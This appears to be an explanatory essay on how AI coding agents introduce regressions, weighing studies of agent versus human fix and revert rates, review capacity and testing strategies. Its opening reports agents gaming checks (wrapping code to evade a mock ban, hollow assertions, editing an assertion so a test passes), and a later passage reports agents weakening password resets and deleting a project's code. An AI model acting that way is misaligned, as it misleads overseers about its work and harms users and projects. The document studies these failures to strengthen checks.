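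Agents get around other rules in a similar way. Salesforce's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* describes agents that were forbidden to use mocks (stand-ins for real parts of a program in a test) and instead wrote a thin wrapper that did the same job. When the company demanded more coverage, agents added assertions that ran lines without testing their logic. In *SPARC*, the repair agent sometimes changed an assertion to match a trivial output, so the test passed without exercising the algorithm it was meant to check.

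### How one developer uses the loop

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes an attempt to see how far feedback alone would go when agents had hardly any written guidance on code quality. The agents rebuilt an internal web application. The article calls the checks "sensors". While an agent works, it gets results from a type checker, a linter, Semgrep, the test suite and a tool that enforces which parts of the program may import which others. The same checks run again in continuous integration, on a clean machine. From time to time, a language model does slower reviews of security and the program's overall structure.

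The developer rewrote many of the linter's messages for the agent. In the warning about a missing type, for example, the developer now explains why types are useful, asks the agent to judge whether this one is worth adding, and lets it suppress the warning if it writes down its reason. The agent may also slightly raise limits such as the maximum length of a function. Unlike after a suppression, the linter will then warn again if the function keeps growing.

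These exceptions were a good place to start a code review. A list of the warnings an agent ignored is much shorter than the full change, and it shows where the agent made a judgement that somebody should check. The agent often raised the limit on how complicated a function could be, although it suggested good improvements when the developer pressed it. The developer later found that this rule had no rewritten message telling the agent to raise the limit only as a last resort.

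Feedback also had unwanted effects on the code. Limits on length led the agent to split the user interface into ever smaller pieces, which had to pass long lists of values to one another. Each new set of rules flagged both real and irrelevant problems, and the developer worries that too many warnings could lead an agent to rewrite code needlessly. The article describes one person's experience with one application and includes no count of regressions.

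It does show a gap in the feedback from tests. The agents had written the whole test suite, and one file had 100% statement coverage because a large test of the whole application happened to run every statement in it. When the developer ran mutation testing, 13 mutants in that file survived. If an agent had broken the file in one of those ways, the tests would still have passed, and the agent would have had no sign that anything needed repair. Mutation testing was too slow to run continuously, so the developer started it by hand, and an agent helped decide which tests to strengthen first.

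*Agentic Code Quality* (2026), an essay without measurements of its own, argues more generally that checks should give agents feedback throughout their work instead of in a single review at the end, because agents write more code than people can read. If changes arrive faster than the checks can handle, a team has to add checking capacity, slow the agents down or accept lower quality.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* points out that when an old test fails, either the new code is wrong or the intended behaviour has changed and the test is out of date. The failure message is the same in both cases. The `parse_price` request mentions only currency signs, so an agent that sees the blank-price test fail has good reason to restore `None`. If the request had been to "make price parsing more robust", the agent could reasonably have decided to change the test.

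## Whether agents should be expected to make mistakes as humans do

No check will catch some regressions, and programmers disagree about how much that matters when agents write the code. In an online exchange in early 2026, a critic of agents argued that tests describe only a small part of what a program does, so an agent that relies on them will keep changing behaviour nobody asked it to change. A defender of agents answered that tests don't need to catch everything, because people make mistakes too and we should expect some from agents.

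The defender did not want to rely on tests alone, and proposed starting from a mature, well-organised project and giving the agent small tasks that each change one thing. Static analysis would show which parts of the product a change could affect, and a person would then try working copies of the program from before and after the change. Automated tests would cover the core functions.

The critic doubted that any other description of a program's behaviour would be easier to understand than the code, arguing that if one existed, programmers would have found it in the past 75 years. The defender replied that powerful tools already exist, but most people avoid them because they are hard to learn and take extra effort, and that agents have made these obstacles matter less. This reply has held up fairly well, as Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show.

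The rest of the defence depends on how often agents make mistakes compared with people, whether the same safeguards catch both kinds of mistake, and how many changes the agents make.

### The same error rate with more changes

The number of regressions that escape is easy to calculate:

escaped regressions = changes × regression rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a team makes 100 changes a month, 5% of them contain a regression, and its checks catch 75% of those, an average of 1.25 regressions a month reach users. If the team then adopts agents that are as reliable as its programmers and makes 400 changes a month, each change is as safe as before, but an average of 5 regressions a month reach users.

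To get back to 1.25 missed regressions, the team's checks would have to catch 93.75% of regressions, or the agents would have to cause regressions in only 1.25% of changes. In general, if a team makes *k* times as many changes at the same regression rate, it has to cut the share of regressions its checks miss to 1/*k* of what it was to keep the number missed the same.

Fourfold growth is plausible. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny of Claude Code as saying he merged 259 pull requests in thirty days, all written by Claude. Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) reports that Cherny said Anthropic's output had risen eightfold. If the number of changes rose as much, checks that used to miss 25% of regressions would have to miss only about 3% to let through no more than before.

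A team might reasonably decide not to go back to 1.25, because if all 400 changes are as useful as the original 100, the ratio of benefit to harm is unchanged. But a team usually does its most valuable work first, so the extra 300 changes are probably worth less on average. Customers also notice the total number of failures rather than the rate per change.

### Do agents break things more often than people?

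Nobody has a good comparison of the mistakes that agents and people make before their code is checked. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts from a project written entirely by Claude. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code (14.3%), it introduced an error that was gone by the next commit. Eight of these errors were in tests, four were in the program, and three were old tests that Claude had failed to update. There is no comparable figure for people, because bug trackers and project histories don't record the errors that programmers fix before committing their code.

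Comparisons are easier after a change has been merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that repaired an earlier one within 30 days. They collected later fixes to the same files and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each one corrected a fault that the earlier change introduced. A human checked a sample of the fixes the model accepted and found that the model was right about 90% of them.

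Other studies count reverts, which undo earlier changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched for reverts in the 90 days after a merge. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted reverts of single commits. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, compared revert rates inside a large technology company. The researchers work at Google, and their "AI-generated" code includes autocompleted lines as well as agents' work.

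| Study | What it counted | Agents or AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests that needed a fix | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests followed by a revert | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Reverted commits, Claude Code's projects | 1.1% | 1.6% |
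| | Reverted commits, OpenHands' projects | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| | Reverted commits, Aider's projects | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Tran and colleagues | Revert rate relative to people's | About 0.9 | 1 |

Within the same projects, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In Kraishan's data, only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differed from people's by more than chance would explain, and they did so in opposite directions.

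Neither the rate of fixes nor the rate of reverts tracks mistakes very closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and Kraishan both used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, yet Codex had the highest rate of fixes among the five agents and the lowest rate of reverts. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. There is less reason to undo a change when a repair takes one more prompt, and the same agent opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' pull requests.

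Kraishan's method also looks for any commit that has a revert-like message and touches the file the pull request changed most. In a file that changes often, this may include reverts of other people's work, which could explain why the human revert rate is 11.5%, compared with about 1% to 2% in the commit-level study.

People also choose which tasks to give to agents, and may well keep the hardest for themselves. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs, and found that agents introduced bugs at rates comparable to people's or lower. But the agents in that study may also have been given easier tasks.

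CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* reports a much wider gap, with 1.7 times as many bugs and 75% more logic and correctness errors in pull requests written with AI than in human ones. CodeRabbit sells automated code review and published these figures in a sponsored article. Teams might also fix many of these problems before merging the pull requests.

Depending on the agent and the measure, the failure rate for agents' accepted changes ranged from about a fifth of people's to about 1.6 times as high. A low failure rate after the checks doesn't mean that agents made few mistakes before them, so these figures give the defender less support than they seem to. In the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, received 1.92 times as many comments that the reviewer required the author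 to resolve, and took 19% longer to merge. Some of this must be due to size, since the median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human one 33. Still, the low revert rate came partly from extra work by reviewers and automated checks, and a team without that capacity shouldn't expect the same result.

Reverts also don't capture gradual declines in efficiency, because people rarely revert a change that makes a function use slightly more compute. Over the year, compute use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

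### What maintainers would accept

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide what gets into those projects, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all but 31 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years ago, and they did not know who had written which patch.

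Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches but only a third to a half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR concludes that about half of the agents' passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for maintainers' inconsistency.

Most of this is not about regressions. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, for example by being too long or not following the project's style. Only breaking other code is clearly a regression. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that patches which would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved the quality.

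The comparison also favours people. The human patches had already been reviewed and revised, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR says the conditions were unequal. The maintainers saw no linter or test results and may have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

Experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had already accepted and used. Human code has never met an exact standard, so it would be odd to hold agents to one.

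### Small tasks and trials of the program

There is less evidence for the defender's other safeguards. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Ten of the smaller pull requests would together need about 1.6 times as many fixes as the single large one (10 divided by 6.1), so this finding doesn't quite support keeping tasks small. The number of commits is also a poor measure of size, because difficult changes take more commits.

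The better reasons for small tasks are practical. A reviewer can read the whole change, and a team can undo it without losing other work.

Trying out a program can reveal problems that tests miss. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* advises never assuming that generated code works until it has been run, and says that passing tests don't guarantee that it works. Willison (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already written automated tests, to try a new database option by hand. The model found two minor problems.

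In the web shop, a person could run the old and new imports side by side. The results would look the same on a tidy sample file, but on last week's real files the old version would hold several rows for review and the new one would hold none. A trial depends on its inputs just as a test does, but real files are more likely to contain a blank price than a made-up sample is. But at ten minutes per change, checking 400 changes a month this way would take 67 hours.

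### Unfamiliar mistakes and repeated ones

Agents' mistakes could be harder to catch than people's, even if they were equally frequent. Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that a few tests are often enough for a human's program because we know what mistakes people typically make. An agent may make much stranger mistakes, so it should have to provide stronger assurance.

*Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together* describes mistakes that agents made on its author's teams. One agent made password resets easier to simplify development, which opened a security hole in the live system. Another deleted all of a project's Python code. A careless person could make either mistake, but few reviewers would think to check for them.

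The errors in AI and human code do differ, though not always in the same way. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more unused code, leftover debugging and high-risk security weaknesses in the output of three older models, while human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. Kraishan studied whole pull requests instead, and found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people.

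Ferdous and colleagues found that agents made potentially breaking changes more often than people did in refactoring and routine maintenance. This is probably the difference that matters most for regressions. Reviewers who are used to human colleagues may approve refactoring and maintenance work without checking it closely.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* observes that tangled code misleads agents much as it misleads people, for instance by hiding a duplicate that also needs changing. Reviewers and test writers have to imagine what might go wrong, but a tool that compares the old and new versions of the code on thousands of inputs can catch mistakes that nobody predicted.

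Agents also repeat their mistakes, and a model's bad habit can turn up in every project that uses the model, not just in one programmer's work. In the C++ code that Tran and colleagues studied, two categories of warning made up 82% of the excess warnings in AI-generated code. Using a different model may not help much. In BOBA-Bench, two models often first failed on the same request, and *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by the engineer Dan Luu, reports that successive models from two companies proposed many of the same bad ideas for a program that plays board games.

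The formula for escaped regressions gives only an average, which can be misleading when an agent repeats the same error. If an agent tends to replace missing values with zero in the functions that read prices, weights and stock levels, the checks will catch either all of these errors or none. An average of 1.25 escaped regressions a month could then mean 15 at once and no others that year.

A team that knows about a repeated mistake can remove it with a single rule. An instruction to the model may not be enough. When Tran and colleagues told a model which kinds of inefficiency to avoid, warnings about them fell by only 11% in a trial on 50 functions. A linter rule that blocks the change is more reliable, if a linter can recognise the mistake.

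### Who still understands the code

Teams catch some regressions only because somebody remembers how the program works. Nobody documented the blank-price rule, but whoever wrote `import_row` knew it and would probably have noticed that the new `parse_price` broke it.

Willison quotes two programmers who think agents are eroding this knowledge. Armin Ronacher points out that changing a colleague's code used to require reading it and asking questions, which was slow but gave the team a shared understanding of its system. Florian Herrengt imagines a team asking an AI to fix the same bug for the fourth time. The person who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks Claude, and nobody can tell whether the answer is true. Willison himself has had a better experience. He asks Claude several times a day to explain how open-source software works, and can now explore code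 he would never have had time to read.

These are opinions, but there are some figures on how often people review agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026. Some of this code may still have been read, because a developer who checks and merges their own agent's work may not count as a reviewer. But half of the Codex pull requests in Amplifying's sample were merged within 11 minutes, which left little time to read them.

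Where people do review, the work is piling up. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews. Claude Code's pull requests were much larger than the other agents' and waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first review, compared with one to four hours for the rest. Kraishan expects human attention to become the scarce resource. If a reviewer has four times as many changes to read in the same time, the detection rate will probably fall when the formula requires it to rise.

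### A higher bar, or no routine review

Cherny draws a stricter conclusion than the defender. In a September 2026 remark quoted by Willison, Cherny wrote that production code by Claude "should have a higher bar" than human code. Anthropic uses many lint rules and tests, has Claude test the whole product from the outside, runs fuzzers daily, and automates code review, security review and refactoring. Cherny warns that without these, a team can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain. The admission is notable because Cherny works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the arithmetic supports the higher bar.

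How well such measures work is less clear. Cherny told a Fortune conference in June that review by several Claude agents with different perspectives catches "pretty much every bug", but gave no figures. The models that reviewed each other's work in BOBA-Bench did little better than guessing, although the cases were unusually hard.

Luu would replace routine human review with much heavier testing. Luu's model is Centaur, a processor company where Luu worked until 2013. It had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and almost nobody wrote tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock. Roughly 80% of them generated new random tests, and the rest reran old tests that had once found a bug. Running through all the old tests took three months. Before committing a change, a designer ran a short selection that took about ten minutes. Colleagues reviewed code only when someone wanted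 a second opinion on tricky code. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

Luu points out that running a thousand different tests a day is more likely to find a bug than running the same test a thousand times, and this applies to any team. Luu also argues that companies that cite their millions of users as a reason to keep review already ship far more bugs than Centaur did.

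But Centaur spent more than half of its effort on testing, and its testers were specialists. Agents don't yet have that skill. Luu finds that the fuzzers agents write often expose serious bugs within minutes but miss basic cases, and that the agents need a person to direct them.

Random tests also need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is correct. A processor has a detailed specification of what each instruction should do, while the shop's rule for blank prices exists only in the code. Luu reports that random testing has worked for ordinary software in every case so far, despite hearing many reasons why it can't. It would work for the shop if somebody stated the rule or compared the results with those of the old version.

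Cherny and Luu disagree less than they seem to. Both want automated checks that scale with the number of changes, which human reading of code cannot do. Besides tests, Luu recommends releasing changes to a few users first and watching what happens.

### What a mistake costs

The defender's claim that tests needn't catch everything is true for some programs, but acting on it is reckless where escaped regressions are expensive. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 75% to 93.75% prevents 3.75 escaped regressions a month. If each would cost the business $50, better checks are worth about $190 a month, too little to justify the effort for almost any team. At $20,000 each, the checks are worth $75,000 a month.

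The harm a fault does depends partly on how many people it reaches before somebody stops it. In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage only if the team notices the fault during the early stage. Luu compared major incidents with support requests and found that there were typically about 200 affected users for every request.

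Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers a day and gives a new version to 5% of them. If the checkout crashes for all 500, the shop can expect two or three complaints on the first day. A fault that affects one in 50 of them would reach ten people a day, and at Luu's ratio the first complaint would come after about 20 days. By then the shop would probably have released the version to everyone.

The blank-price regression is even worse, because customers who get free items have little reason to complain. A monitor would work better than relying on complaints. If the shop first tried the new import on a few suppliers' files and counted the rows held for review, it would see the count drop to zero on the first day.

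The harm a mistake does also depends on how hard it is to undo. The agent that deleted all of a project's code did little lasting harm, since there was a backup on GitHub. The shop can restore the old `parse_price` in minutes, but it can't easily get back goods it has already shipped for free. A change that deletes customers' records, sends emails or pays out money may be impossible to reverse.

Undoing a change also gets harder with time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came after the first week. At Cherny's pace of 259 pull requests in thirty days, a project takes on about 60 more changes in a week, and some will depend on the faulty one. SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench both found that agents do worse when they build on broken code.

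A team can therefore accept different error rates for different kinds of agent work. The shop could let agents change page layouts with only automated checks and a staged release, and accept that a button will sometimes end up in the wrong place. For code that sets prices, deletes data or moves money, it should compare the old and new versions on real files and have someone who knows the rules approve the change.
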